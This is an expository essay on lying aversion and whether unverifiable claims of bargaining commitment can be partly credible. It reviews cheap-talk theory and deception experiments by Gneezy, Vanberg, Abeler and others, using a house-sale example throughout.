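# Lying aversion and the credibility of costless commitment claims

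## Costless claims of commitment and what partial credibility means

A commitment claim is a statement that the speaker is bound to a course of action, or will follow it whatever happens. People make such claims when they haggle, call strikes, settle lawsuits and threaten one another, and economists have studied since at least the 1950s when a listener has reason to believe them. Suppose a woman selling a house tells the only interested buyer that she can't accept less than $19,000, because a contract with a third party would make her forfeit $5,000 if she did. She doesn't show him the contract, so he has to decide how much to believe her. The same question now arises with AI agents that bargain on someone's behalf and have been trained by their developers not to lie.

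If the seller really has signed the contract, she is in a strong position. Say the house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and she would part with it for $16,000. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, each knows the other would concede rather than lose the deal, and without the contract nothing singles out a price. The contract makes $19,000 the lowest price she would accept. At $18,000 she would keep only $13,000 after the $5,000 forfeit, which is less than the house is worth to her, so she would rather not sell. The buyer can pay $19,000 and gain $1,000, or leave with nothing.

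In Schelling's (1956) *An Essay on Bargaining*, the roles are reversed. The buyer makes an enforceable bet that he will pay no more than $16,000, and the seller can then only take the offer or leave it. Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by irreversibly giving up freedom of choice, provided the other side can see that she has done so. He found the same tactic in the purchasing agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, and in union officials who stir up their members until the negotiators could not accept a wage below $2 even if they wanted to.

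Binding oneself is useful only if the other side can see it. Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false, which gives people who are truly bound an advantage. A healthy man can have a reputable doctor confirm his health, and a seller with a contract can show the contract. But often the speaker has no proof to show. The contract may be confidential, the board may be unreachable, or the speaker may be bound only by a state of mind.

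Suppose a seller has signed nothing. If she says the same sentence and the buyer believes her, she gets $19,000 where she might otherwise have settled for $18,000. If he doesn't believe her, she is no worse off. She has the same reason to say it as the bound seller, and the buyer can work this out. He expects to hear it equally from bound sellers, who cannot or will not back down, and from unbound sellers, who would back down if he resisted, so hearing it doesn't help him tell which kind he is facing.

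### Cheap talk

A costless claim of commitment is usually called cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe such messages as costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable, meaning that they cost nothing to send, don't oblige the sender to do anything, and can't be checked by the listener. The sender can still gain a good deal if the listener acts on the message, which is why she might lie.

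Cheap talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin imagine a firm hiring Sally for one of two jobs without knowing whether her ability is high or low. In their first version, Sally prefers the job that suits her ability, so she states her ability truthfully and the firm believes her. In the second version, the demanding job pays better, and Sally wants it even if her ability is low. A low-ability Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 1 from the easy job, while the firm gets 0 from giving her the demanding job and 3 from giving her the easy one. Both types of Sally will therefore say that their ability is high, and the firm learns nothing.

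Our house seller is in the second situation. She wants the buyer to think she is bound, whether or not she is. Farrell and Rabin also discuss an intermediate case, which goes back to a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, where the speaker wants to seem only slightly better than she is. Rough statements can then be credible, because any exaggeration available to her would mislead the listener more than she wants. This helps little with commitment claims, since an unbound seller wants the buyer to believe fully that she is bound.

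Some declarations that look like cheap talk do commit the speaker. Schelling pointed out that a public declaration can itself create a commitment if retreating would mean an intolerable loss of prestige or bargaining reputation. This requires an audience that learns both the opening position and the final outcome, so a declaration creates no such commitment between strangers who meet once and settle in private.

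### Lies, deception and the cost of lying

The argument so far assumes that speakers will say whatever benefits them. Farrell and Rabin adopt that assumption knowingly (they call their speaker "ruthless economic Sally") and concede in a footnote that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. As evidence they cite a bargaining experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues, in which subjects who could talk to each other realised more of the gains from trade than the theoretical upper bound. This evidence is indirect, whereas a direct test has to make lying profitable and count the people who decline to lie, as the economist Uri Gneezy did in an experiment published in 2005.

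Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, defines a lie by the literal content of the message. The speaker knows which of a set of possible states of the world is the true one. A message has an accepted meaning if both sides understand it to say that the true state lies in some particular part of that set, and it is a lie if the true state lies outside that part. Suppose the state is the lowest price our seller is free to accept. "I cannot take less than $19,000" then means that this price is at least $19,000. If the price is really $16,000, she has lied. If it is $19,500, she has told the truth, though in Sobel's terms not the whole truth.

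This definition does not depend on what the speaker hopes to achieve or what the listener ends up believing. Many philosophers since Augustine would object that a lie also requires an intention to deceive. Sobel replies partly with evidence from Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who gave subjects eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether she meant to deceive. All three factors affected whether subjects called the statement a lie, but the four stories they most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed her statement to be false. The definition is also practical for commitment claims, because the seller can know that she would be lying without guessing how the buyer will interpret her claim.

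Deception, by contrast, depends on the listener. Sobel calls a message deceptive if it leaves the listener with beliefs further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent would have. Letters of recommendation that inflate a candidate's merits contain lies, but they deceive no one if readers discount the inflation correctly. A seller can also deceive a buyer without lying. She could truthfully say that several owners on her street have signed contracts of this kind, hoping he will wrongly conclude that she is one of them.

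A listener who ignores a message cannot be deceived by it, so it is unclear whether a seller whom nobody believes can be lying. An online essay, *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, discusses a similar case in which predators copy the mating signal of their prey. Once the prey have adapted, the signal no longer indicates whether a mate or a predator sent it, and the essay raises the question of whether a lie that everyone expects is still a lie. On Sobel's definitions it is, because the unbound seller has said something false in words whose meaning both sides share, even though she has deceived nobody.

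People can dislike saying something false even when it would fool no one. If this dislike keeps enough uncommitted sellers from claiming to be committed, the claim carries some information.

Lying aversion is the willingness to give up a gain rather than make a false statement. Theorists model it as a lying cost, which they subtract from the liar's payoff. A seller with a lying cost of $1,500 will not invent a contract to gain an extra $1,000, but a seller with a lying cost of $200 will. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models a cost that grows with the distance between the claim and the truth and is scaled by a single parameter. When the parameter is zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. As it grows without limit, speakers come close to telling the truth.

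Kartik argues that real communication usually falls between these extremes, and gives several reasons why lying might be costly: an audit may catch the liar, falsifying the evidence may take effort, or people may be averse to lying. The first two don't apply to a bare claim of commitment that nobody can check, so only the aversion remains.

### Reporting a fact and announcing an intention

"I have bound myself" and "I will not back down" can serve the same purpose in a negotiation, but only the first reports something the speaker has already done, such as signing a contract. It is therefore true or false when she says it. The second announces her future conduct, so whether it is honest depends on what she intends at the time. If she already plans to give in when pressed, she is lying. If she means it but gives in a week later, she has gone back on her word but did not lie.

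Schelling gives an example of the second kind in which it is hard to say whether the buyer was bluffing. The seller knows that the buyer would pay up to twenty, but the buyer says he is firmly resolved not to go above sixteen, and the seller gives in. If the buyer felt resolved because he was sure the seller would yield, he can say afterwards that he was not fooling. Schelling concluded that "bluffing" does not describe what happened.

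An aversion to lying restricts claims about existing commitments more than statements of intent. An unbound seller who will not lie cannot claim to have a contract unless she signs one. But she can sincerely say "I will not back down" at no cost, by resolving not to, and that resolve may disappear as soon as the buyer challenges her. If anything holds her to her statement then, it has to be a dislike of breaking her word, which is a different motive from an aversion to lying.

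Farrell and Rabin also treat talk about intentions separately, and offer two tests for it. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives her a reason to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to dine together, passes both tests. A seller's "I will not back down" fails the first, because she would like to be believed just as much if she planned to give way. It does better on the second, because a seller who expects the buyer to pay has a reason to hold her price, but she loses that reason once he refuses.

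American legal ethics draws a line in a similar place. Under the ABA's *Formal Opinion 06-439* (2006), issued by the ethics committee of the American Bar Association, a lawyer who understates a client's willingness to make concessions is posturing, and has not made a false statement of material fact. The law firm McGuireWoods gives the example of a lawyer who says that her client does not wish to settle for more than $50. She may say that, but she may not turn it into a false factual statement about the corporation's board. By Sobel's definition the permitted sentence is a lie too, if the client would happily pay $80. The profession tolerates it all the same, so a listener should probably give less weight to a lawyer's stated position than to her report of what a board has decided. (A lawyer who risks discipline for a false report is also no longer engaged in pure cheap talk.)

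In ordinary speech the two kinds blur. "I can't go any lower" may refer to a contract or to a mood.

### Partial credibility

If some unbound sellers will not make the claim, then hearing it is evidence that the seller is bound. The strength of this evidence is measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often sellers make the claim when it is true than when it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given evidence, hearing the claim multiplies the odds that the seller is bound by this ratio.

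Suppose one seller in five is bound, so that the odds are 1 to 4, and suppose that every bound seller makes the claim and half of the unbound ones do. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, and the buyer's new odds are

1/4 × 2 = 1/2,

or one chance in three that she is bound, up from one in five. Had every unbound seller made the claim, the ratio would have been 1 and the buyer would have stayed at one in five. Had none of them made it, he could have been certain. A claim has partial credibility when it falls in between, raising the listener's belief without making him sure. The question about any costless claim of commitment is therefore how far its likelihood ratio rises above 1.

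A ratio of 2 does not raise the buyer's belief much if bound sellers are rare. If only one seller in a hundred is bound, the buyer's estimate that he faces a bound seller rises from 1% to about 2%, and he would need a ratio of 99 to reach even odds. The ratio can also drop below 1 if most sellers with a real contract show it, because those who only talk about a contract will then mostly have none.

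Silence is also informative, because when every bound seller makes the claim, a seller who doesn't must be unbound, and the buyer knows to push. Sobel has an example with this structure, in which one type of speaker always sends a certain message and the other sends it only some of the time, so anyone who sends the alternative reveals her type. An honest unbound seller therefore gives up the bluff and also reveals her weakness. The unbound sellers who lie profit from her honesty, because if no unbound seller were honest, the buyer would ignore every claim.

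The value of a costless claim depends heavily on how many people will turn down a profitable lie. If every bound speaker makes the claim and a share r of the unbound refuse to, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − r). When a tenth of the unbound refuse, the ratio is about 1.1, so the claim should barely change the buyer's belief. The ratio is 2 when half refuse and 10 when nine tenths do.

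## Gneezy's deception game

People may turn down a profitable lie out of kindness rather than a dislike of lying. A seller who admits that she has no contract may be averse to lying, or she may not want to take another $1,000 from the buyer. Gneezy (2005), in *Deception*, designed an experiment to tell these motives apart. He placed it between two extreme positions: that of Augustine and Kant, who condemned every lie, and that of economic theory, which assumes a selfish speaker who lies whenever he gains from it.

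### The design

Two people play, a sender and a receiver. The sender sees two options, A and B, and the amount each would pay to her and to the receiver. She then sends him one of two messages, either "Option A will earn you more money than option B" or the same sentence with the letters swapped. The receiver picks an option, and the experimenter pays both players accordingly. The receiver never sees the amounts, and he doesn't know whether the sender's interests conflict with his own.

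There were three versions of the game, which experimenters call treatments, and 75 pairs of students played each one.

| Treatment | Option A (sender, receiver) | Option B (sender, receiver) | Sender's gain from B | Receiver's loss from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5, $6 | $6, $5 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $5, $15 | $6, $5 | $1 | $10 |
| 3 | $5, $15 | $15, $5 | $10 | $10 |

In every treatment, option A pays the receiver more and option B pays the sender more, so the message in favour of A is true and the message in favour of B is a lie. Both messages are cheap talk, and each makes a factual claim, as a seller does when she says she has signed a contract.

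The treatments change one amount at a time. Lying earns the sender $1 in treatments 1 and 2, but it costs the receiver $1 in treatment 1 and $10 in treatment 2. In treatment 3, the receiver still loses $10, but the sender gains $10 instead of $1.

In treatment 1, 36% of senders lied. The share fell to 17% in treatment 2, where the lie hurt the receiver much more, and rose to 52% in treatment 3, where it also paid the sender much more. Nearly half of the senders in treatment 3 told the truth even with $10 at stake.

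A lie earns the sender something only if the receiver acts on it. About 80% of receivers followed the message, and senders expected roughly that. A sender in treatment 1 could therefore expect 0.8 × $6 + 0.2 × $5 = $5.80 from lying and 0.8 × $5 + 0.2 × $6 = $5.20 from telling the truth, so honesty cost her 60 cents on average. It cost the same in treatment 2, but $6 in treatment 3, where she could expect $13 from lying and $7 from telling the truth.

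### Taking the money without lying

These figures don't yet establish an aversion to lying. A sender in treatment 2 may think it wrong to take $10 from a stranger to gain $1, even if she can do it without lying. Gneezy therefore ran a matching dictator game, in which one player chose directly between A and B and the other had no say. The amounts were the same as in the table above. Since the dictator sent no message, she could take the option that paid her more without lying.

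Gneezy carried out the dictator's choice with 80% probability. If he had always carried it out, a dictator in treatment 1 would have gained a sure $1 by choosing B, while a liar could expect to gain only 60 cents. B would then have been more tempting to dictators for a reason unrelated to honesty. The 80% rule gave a dictator who chose B the same odds of the same payments as a sender who lied.

Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013) compare the two games in *Deception*, a reanalysis that shares its main title with the original paper. The last column below is the share of liars divided by the share of selfish dictators.

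| Treatment | Senders who lied | Dictators who chose B | Gap in points | Liars ÷ selfish dictators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 66% | 30 | 55% |
| 2 | 17% | 42% | 25 | 40% |
| 3 | 52% | 91% | 39 | 57% |

In all three treatments, people sent the false message much less often than dictators chose B, and each difference is statistically significant. If people didn't mind lying, the two rates would have been about the same. Generosity can't easily explain the difference, because a generous person has the same reason to choose A in both games. Gneezy concluded that people care about others and are also averse to lying.

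A sender can mislead without lying. If she expects the receiver to do the opposite of what she says, she can tell him the truth and hope that he picks B. Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013), in *Preferences for Truthfulness*, count this among the difficulties of interpreting such games and credit the point to Matthias Sutter. Some of the apparently honest senders may have been trying to deceive in this way.

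The trick is too rare to explain the gaps, however. Suppose that nobody minded lying and that one sender in five expected the receiver to do the opposite, which fits the average expectation of 80%. In treatment 1, about 66% of senders would want option B, and four fifths of them would lie to get it. The other 34% would want option A, and one fifth of them would also send the false message, to steer a contrary receiver towards A. In total, about 60% would send the false message (0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 34). The same calculation gives 45% in treatment 2 and 75% in treatment 3. The actual shares were 36%, 17% and 52%, more than 20 points lower in each treatment.

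It is harder to say how far the result applies to bargaining. The receiver in this game has no particular reason to be suspicious, since for all he knows the same option is best for both him and the sender. The man buying the house knows that the seller wants him to believe in her contract. Gibson and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Rode in which people were significantly less trusting in a competitive setting than in a cooperative one. The 80% who followed the message are therefore a poor guide to how many buyers would believe a seller. The lying rates may not carry over either, if people find it easier to lie to someone who is already suspicious.

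### Two readings of the same figures

Gneezy interpreted his results to mean that people weigh their own gain from lying against the other person's loss. He found that both amounts matter, and that the average person would rather not lie for a small gain that does the other a lot of harm. He also thought that people care about how an outcome comes about, not just the outcome itself, and that they differ in how much they care. On this view, most people will lie if they gain enough. One person will lie for $1 and another only for $10, and both may require more if the lie would do more harm.

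The simplest account of lying aversion, a fixed cost that is the same whatever the lie does to others, fails by itself. As Battigalli and colleagues point out, it can't explain why lying dropped from 36% to 17% between treatments 1 and 2. The sender's gain was $1 in both, so anyone whose cost was below that gain should have lied in both. (Their own explanation is guilt at disappointing the receiver.)

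But a fixed cost of lying can still be part of the explanation, because the dictator game provides evidence that concern for the receiver matters too. When the receiver's loss rose from $1 to $10, the share of dictators who chose B also fell, from 66% to 42%. Many people evidently don't want to take $10 from a stranger to gain $1, so they have no motive to lie in treatment 2, whatever they think about lying.

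Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, used this to propose a rival interpretation, in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome the lie would bring. Generous people in the second group may well prefer the other outcome. On this account, the amounts of money affect which outcome people prefer, but not whether someone who prefers option B will lie to get it.

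If a fixed share of people are willing to lie, and they want option B as often as everyone else does, then the share of senders who lie should equal the share who want B multiplied by the share willing to lie. The dictator game gives the share who want B, so the last column of the table estimates the share willing to lie. Under this hypothesis, that share should be the same in every treatment. The estimates are 55%, 40% and 57%.

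Those figures are closer to constant than they look. Across the three treatments combined, the share willing to lie is about 53%. Under the two-kinds hypothesis, we would then expect 0.53 × 0.66 × 75, or about 26, liars among the 75 senders in treatment 1, about 17 in treatment 2 and about 36 in treatment 3. Gneezy's reported percentages correspond to 27, 13 and 39. With 75 senders, chance alone would typically move each count by about four, and the dictator percentages are themselves estimates from a sample.

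The data also fit Gneezy's reading. If people weigh their own gain against the other's loss when deciding whether to lie, the share willing to lie should be lowest in treatment 2, where the gain is small and the loss large, and it is. But if 57% of those who wanted B had lied in treatment 2, as in treatment 3, 18 students would have lied instead of 13, a difference too small to decide between the two theories.

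The assumption that honest people want option B as often as everyone else is also doubtful, because honest people may be more generous. If they are, the people still willing to take $10 from a stranger to gain $1 would be an unusually selfish group, and the share of them willing to lie should be highest in treatment 2. It was lowest there, so allowing for this difference in generosity makes the two-kinds hypothesis fit a little worse, though not by enough to reject it.

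Hurkens and Kartik then tested their two-kinds hypothesis in new experiments broadly similar to the original. They again found an aversion to lying. Their new data could not reject the hypothesis, which is weaker than confirming it, since data from such a design may be unable to reject the alternative either.

The choice between the readings matters a good deal for commitment claims. If Hurkens and Kartik are right, the 53% figure implies that about 47% of unbound sellers would never invent a contract, however much money was involved. The likelihood ratio for the claim would be 1/0.53, or about 1.9, and it would be the same whether the bluff was worth $1,000 or $100,000. If Gneezy is right, larger sums would tempt more sellers to lie and the ratio would slide towards 1, so a buyer should trust the claim least when he has most to lose. (Both calculations take students playing for a few dollars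 as a guide to people who sell houses, which is a stretch.)

### A test with a price list

To separate the readings, an experiment has to vary how much money the same person gives up by being honest. It helps if nobody else's money is involved, because generosity then has no effect. Gibson and colleagues ran an experiment along these lines with 261 students at the University of Zurich, about half of them in economics and finance. Each student played a chief executive announcing quarterly earnings. The true figure was 31 cents per share, and the market expected 35. Participants learned that announcing 35 was within the legal limits of accounting. A computer played the market and accepted whatever they announced.

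Each participant made the choice five times. Announcing 35 cents always paid 1.50 Swiss francs, while announcing the true 31 cents paid 0.30, 0.60, 0.90, 1.20 or 1.50 francs. Telling the truth therefore cost between 0 and 1.20 francs, depending on the choice.

If the lying cost is infinite for some people and zero for the rest, the share who tell the truth should be the same at every positive price. If the cost varies smoothly from person to person, some people will tell the truth at low prices and lie at higher ones.

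Standard economic theory predicted that everyone would lie, but 32% of participants did not. Participants were less likely to tell the truth when honesty cost them more, and this effect remained significant after the researchers controlled for demographic and psychological differences. They concluded that people fall on a spectrum between pure truth-tellers and pure opportunists.

This is fairly good evidence against two fixed kinds of people, at least when it comes to the liar's own gain. It doesn't test the other half of Gneezy's reading, that people also lie less when the lie does more harm, because inflating the earnings took money from nobody. The questionnaire also listed five prices one after another, which may have prompted people to think about price when they otherwise would not have. The lie was mild, legal under the rules of the exercise and told to a computer, and it never gained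 the liar more than 1.20 francs, or about a dollar. Someone who would shade an earnings figure under those conditions might still refuse to tell another person something flatly false.

Gibson and colleagues mention another finding that is hard to reconcile with two fixed kinds of people. Gneezy, Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that participants who lied in a sender-receiver game were more likely to give to charity afterwards than those who had told the truth. If lying meant nothing to the liars, they would have no obvious reason to give more. The pattern makes more sense if at least some of them disliked lying but did it because the money was worth it.

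## What people are averse to when they avoid lying

Suppose our house seller has signed nothing and decides not to invent a contract, although the lie would bring her another $1,000. She could have any of four motives, which would lead her to different choices in other circumstances.

She may object to the false statement itself, regardless of who hears it or what results. She would then refuse to lie even to help the buyer, but would willingly take the same $1,000 if she could get it without saying anything false.

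Or she may care about the buyer, who loses whatever she gains. In that case she would pass up the $1,000 even if she could take it without lying, and she would readily tell him a lie that left him better off.

Guilt aversion is a dislike of giving others less than one thinks they expected. A seller with this motive feels bad about charging a buyer $19,000 if she thinks he came expecting to pay $18,000, but not if she thinks he came expecting to pay $19,000, even if she lied to get that price.

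Image concern is a dislike of being thought a liar, whether or not one has lied. A seller with this concern will lie when nobody has reason to suspect her, and she may keep quiet about a real contract if mentioning it would sound like a bluff.

Most people probably have several of these motives at once, so experimenters look for situations in which the motives recommend different things.

### Disappointing the receiver

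Battigalli and colleagues explain the lying rates in Gneezy's deception game by guilt. In the theory they apply, which they call simple guilt, the sender's utility is

u = π₁ − θ × max{0, E − π₂}

Here π₁ is the sender's money, π₂ is the receiver's money, E is the amount the receiver expected before play began, and θ is the sender's sensitivity to guilt. The sender feels guilt only when the receiver gets less than he expected, and the guilt is proportional to the shortfall. If θ is 0.5 and a receiver who expected $12 gets $5, the $7 shortfall hurts the sender as much as losing $3.50 of her own.

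The sender doesn't know E, so she has to guess. Let D(x) be the average shortfall she anticipates if the receiver ends up with x dollars. A successful lie leaves the receiver with $5 in every treatment, instead of $6 in treatment 1 and $15 in treatments 2 and 3. It therefore adds D(5) − D(6) of disappointment in treatment 1, and D(5) − D(15) in the other two. The sender lies if her gain exceeds θ times the added disappointment, or in other words if θ is below the gain divided by the added disappointment. (She can't be sure that the receiver will follow her message, but as long as she thinks he probably will, this shrinks both sides of the comparison equally.)

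Suppose she thinks the receiver is equally likely to expect any amount from $0 to $20. Then D(x) = (20 − x)²/40, which is $5.63 for a receiver who gets $5, $4.90 for one who gets $6 and $0.63 for one who gets $15.

| Treatment | Sender's gain | Added disappointment | She lies if θ is below | Senders who lied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $0.73 | 1.4 | 36% |
| 2 | $1 | $5.00 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 3 | $10 | $5.00 | 2.0 | 52% |

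A higher threshold means that more people fall below it and lie, so the theory puts the treatments in the right order. The order doesn't depend on the guess about expectations I used in the arithmetic, as long as the sender thinks a wide range of expectations is possible. Treatment 2 always has the lowest threshold because it combines the small gain with the large disappointment. Treatment 3 has a higher threshold than treatment 1 because the gain is ten times as large but the disappointment grows by less, since a receiver who expected only $8 doesn't mind missing the rest of the $15.

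The simplest form of concern for the receiver explains the results less well. A sender who put a fixed weight on each dollar the receiver lost would behave the same way in treatments 1 and 3, since her gain equals his loss in both.

But the guilt formula has no term for lying. If the other player expects the same amount in both games, a dictator who takes the larger sum disappoints them as much as a liar does, so the formula predicts that people will take the money equally often. They took it much more often when they didn't have to lie. Battigalli and colleagues accept that guilt alone doesn't fully explain this difference. They suggest that some senders also dislike lying as such, and that receivers who know this expect more from a message than passive players expect from a dictator, which makes a lie more disappointing than a dictator's choice to take the money.

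The theory's best feature is that it allows for lies that trouble nobody. Battigalli and colleagues take an example from the poker player Phil Hellmuth, who once won a hand without showing his cards and told his opponent, Johnny Chan, that he had held a ten and a jack when he had held a ten and a six. Hellmuth writes that he never lies outside poker. Chan presumably expected players to lie about their cards, so the lie did not disappoint his expectations. This is only an anecdote, and Hellmuth did have something to gain, since the truth would have taught Chan about his play. Still, anyone who attributes Hellmuth's honesty elsewhere to a fixed dislike of false statements has to explain why that dislike lapsed at the card table.

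### Lies that help both sides

If a lie makes both people richer, greed, guilt and concern for the receiver all favour telling it. Anyone who still refuses seems to dislike the false statement itself. Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy used this idea in *White Lies* (2012). They told each sender that a die had come up 2 and asked her to send the receiver a message reporting a number from 1 to 6. The receiver then chose a number. Both players got $20 if he chose 2 and $30 if he chose any other number. He knew nothing about these amounts.

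Of 102 senders, 35% truthfully reported the 2. Erat and Gneezy concluded that many people won't lie even when the lie would benefit everyone. Other economists, including Battigalli and colleagues, have cited the result as evidence of a pure aversion to lying.

In *Who never tells a lie?*, Vanberg noticed that this conclusion depends on what the senders expected. Let p be the chance that the receiver chooses the number in the message. If the sender truthfully reports 2, the receiver chooses 2 with probability p. If she reports 5, he chooses 2 only if he rejects 5 and picks 2 at random from the other five numbers, which has probability (1 − p)/5. Telling the truth is therefore worse for both only if p > (1 − p)/5, or p > 1/6. A sender who is sure the receiver will distrust her does best by telling the truth.

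Vanberg repeated the experiment in Heidelberg with 106 senders, paying in euros, and afterwards gave them a short questionnaire. This time 32 senders, or 30%, told the truth. Of those, 24 said they expected the receiver to choose a different number, and all 24 expected the higher payment. The other eight expected the receiver to believe them.

An expectation of disbelief isn't conclusive, because a sender who put p at 40% would also say she expected a different number, yet honesty would cost her something. But 19 of the 24 said they chose their message to get the most money, which makes sense only if they thought p was very low. The other five said one should always tell the truth. Vanberg estimated that between 6% and 16% of the senders had a pure aversion to lying, depending on how he treated the doubtful cases.

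He didn't pay the senders for accurate answers, so the questionnaire is weak evidence. The share claiming to act on principle is more likely to be too high than too low, because someone who told the truth for the money might later claim to have done it on principle, while someone who really hates lying is unlikely to lie on the questionnaire.

Matthias Sutter also used senders' expectations to question Gneezy's original game. In *Deception through telling the truth?!* (2009), he repeated the game and asked senders which option they expected the receiver to choose. Many who told the truth expected the receiver to go against their message, and Sutter counted them as deceivers. This kind of deception can't explain Gneezy's results by itself, but the problem is larger in the white-lie game, where more than half of Vanberg's senders expected the receiver not to follow their message.

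In *Measuring lying aversion*, Gneezy, Rockenbach and Serra-Garcia (2013) made the sender's pay independent of the receiver's response, so senders had no financial reason to try to outguess the receiver. Each sender learned a number from 1 to 6 and then reported a number, earning more for higher reports. The receiver got 10 if he acted on a true report, nothing if he acted on a false one and 3 if he ignored it. Five of the 36 senders told the truth in all 24 rounds, so attempts to outguess the receiver can't fully explain truth-telling. Senders were also less likely to lie after a round in which the receiver had believed their lie and earned nothing, so concern for him probably played a part too.

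Vanberg instead tried to make senders confident that the receiver would follow their reports. In his main new experiment, 36 students played in pairs, which the instructions called teams. The sender saw the roll of a die and reported a number, and the receiver chose one. Both partners knew they would each receive the same amount, either €12 or €6, but only the sender knew whether a right or a wrong choice would bring the €12. Each pair played eight rounds, swapping roles after the fourth.

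Senders told the truth in all 72 cases where a right choice paid more and lied in all 72 where a wrong choice paid more. In 67 of the cases where they lied, they said they expected the receiver to follow their message. An earlier experiment with 40 students, in which receivers could first announce whether they would follow the message, gave the same result in all but four of 160 cases. In those four, the receiver had announced that she wouldn't follow, and the sender adjusted the message accordingly.

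No participant in either experiment accepted lower earnings for both players to avoid making a false statement. If a tenth of students refused on principle to tell such lies, there would be only about a 2% chance that a group of 36 included none of them. This is strong evidence against an unconditional aversion to lying, at least for this kind of lie.

It is less clear what Vanberg's result implies for a seller who invents a contract. Vanberg's partners knew they were on the same side, and the receiver needed the true number only to earn money, so a false report in that game is close to a code between teammates. Vanberg thinks people may be committed to a rule against lying and make exceptions where the rule plainly serves no purpose, so he doesn't conclude that they care only about consequences. A lie that takes $1,000 from a stranger is not an obvious exception.

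Evidence on the other side comes from *Why do people tell the truth?* (López-Pérez and Spiegelman, 2012), which reports an experiment with 258 students in Madrid. A green or blue circle appears on the sender's screen, and she tells the receiver which colour it was. She gets €15 for saying green and €14 for saying blue, whatever the real colour. The receiver gets €10 in every case and knows it, so a lie neither harms the receiver nor lets down their expectations. About 39% of the students chose to report truthfully whichever colour appeared, giving up €1 when the circle was blue. Some 51% chose to say green regardless.

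This looks like an aversion to the false statement itself, but there are two other possible explanations. Vanberg suggests that participants in similar experiments may think that a false report can harm the experimenter, and a student who lied in Madrid did take an extra euro from them. The computer also recorded each student's choices, so students who wanted the experimenters to think well of them had a reason to be honest.

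A smaller group in Madrid, about 8% of the students, chose to say blue whatever they saw, even though this meant giving up a euro and was sometimes false. Only a concern for appearances seems able to explain this choice. It was more common when blue was the more likely colour (11% against 5%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance). One of these students wrote that blue had a 75% chance of coming up, so the receiver would think the message sincere with that probability.

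### Looking honest

Gneezy's original game isn't suited to studying image concern, because the receiver never learned the amounts and couldn't tell whether the sender had cheated him. Most of the evidence comes from a simpler method devised by Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi. Participants roll a die or make some other random draw in private and report the result, earning more money for higher reports. Nobody can tell whether a particular report is true, but the researcher knows how often each result should come up and can estimate from a group's reports how much its members lied.

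Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, pooled the results of 90 studies of this kind and compared them with the predictions of many models. They rejected the models in which people care only about their reputation for honesty, because those models often predict that everyone will make the same report, and this never happened. Eleven models still fitted the data, so they ran four new tests on more than 1,600 subjects to distinguish between them.

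In one test, subjects drew from an urn with two possible results, one of which paid more. When the researchers raised the odds of the high-paying draw from 10% to 60%, the share of low drawers who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. The odds should not have mattered to low drawers if they minded only saying something false, because they had the same lie available and the same money to gain in both cases.

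Image concern can account for this. Suppose 20% of subjects who draw low report high. When only 10% of draws are high, 10 out of 100 subjects report high truthfully and 18 do so falsely, so 64% of high reports are lies. When 60% of draws are high, 60 subjects report high truthfully and 8 do so falsely, so 12% of high reports are lies, and few people would suspect a liar. Abeler and colleagues point out that inequality aversion and disappointment aversion could produce the same shift, so they needed the other tests as well.

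Another test varied whether the researchers could find out the truth. In one treatment the draw took place on a computer that recorded it, so the researchers could later compare each report with the real result. Because subjects might have feared practical consequences, such as being excluded from future experiments, the researchers used a double-blind procedure to reassure them. Subjects exaggerated significantly less when the draw was recorded. An aversion to lying that depends only on the gap between the report and the truth can't explain this, because the gap is the same whether or not anyone can see it.

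Abeler and colleagues led some subjects to expect more high reports from others. This shifted their beliefs by more than 20 percentage points but made no significant difference to what they reported. In Madrid, students who planned to lie expected 84% of the others to lie, while honest students expected 54%. Given Abeler and colleagues' result, the belief probably doesn't cause the lying. López-Pérez and Spiegelman mention two other possible explanations, that people assume others are like themselves and that liars like to think they have company.

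In the last test, the draw was on record, and nobody reported a lower result than the real one, although some of the models predict that some people would. This is consistent with the behavior of the Madrid students who always said blue. Their receiver couldn't see the circle, so a true report of green could still have looked like a lie to him.

Only two of the models survived all four tests, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest. Abeler and colleagues fitted a simple version of one of them to the data, which we can write as

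u = money − c (if she lied) − k × (the probability that a person making her report lied)

The constant c is a fixed cost of lying and k is the strength of the image concern. If c = $1 and k = $4, with the shares of 64% and 12% from the urn example, the lie costs her about $3.57 when high draws are rare and $1.47 when they are common, so a gain of $3 would tempt her only in the second case. Both parts of the cost turned out to be important. The surviving models are only the best of those on the list, and the experiments involve no listener who loses money by believing a report, so they provide little evidence of how much people care about the person they lie to.

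### When each motive stops working

When a seller says "I can't take less than $19,000", it matters to the buyer which of these motives might have kept the seller from lying, because each one stops working under different conditions.

Of these aversions, a dislike of making false statements applies in the widest range of situations. It restrains a seller who will never see the buyer again, whose lie nobody could discover, and who has no sympathy for the buyer, as may be true of a speaker who makes a threat. It fails when the seller values the money more than he dislikes lying. If Vanberg is right about exceptions, it also fails when the seller thinks the rule against lying has no point, and someone who regards haggling as a game in which everybody bluffs may well think so.

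A seller's concern for the buyer depends on who the buyer is. A seller might be unwilling to take $1,000 from a young couple but willing to take it from a property company.

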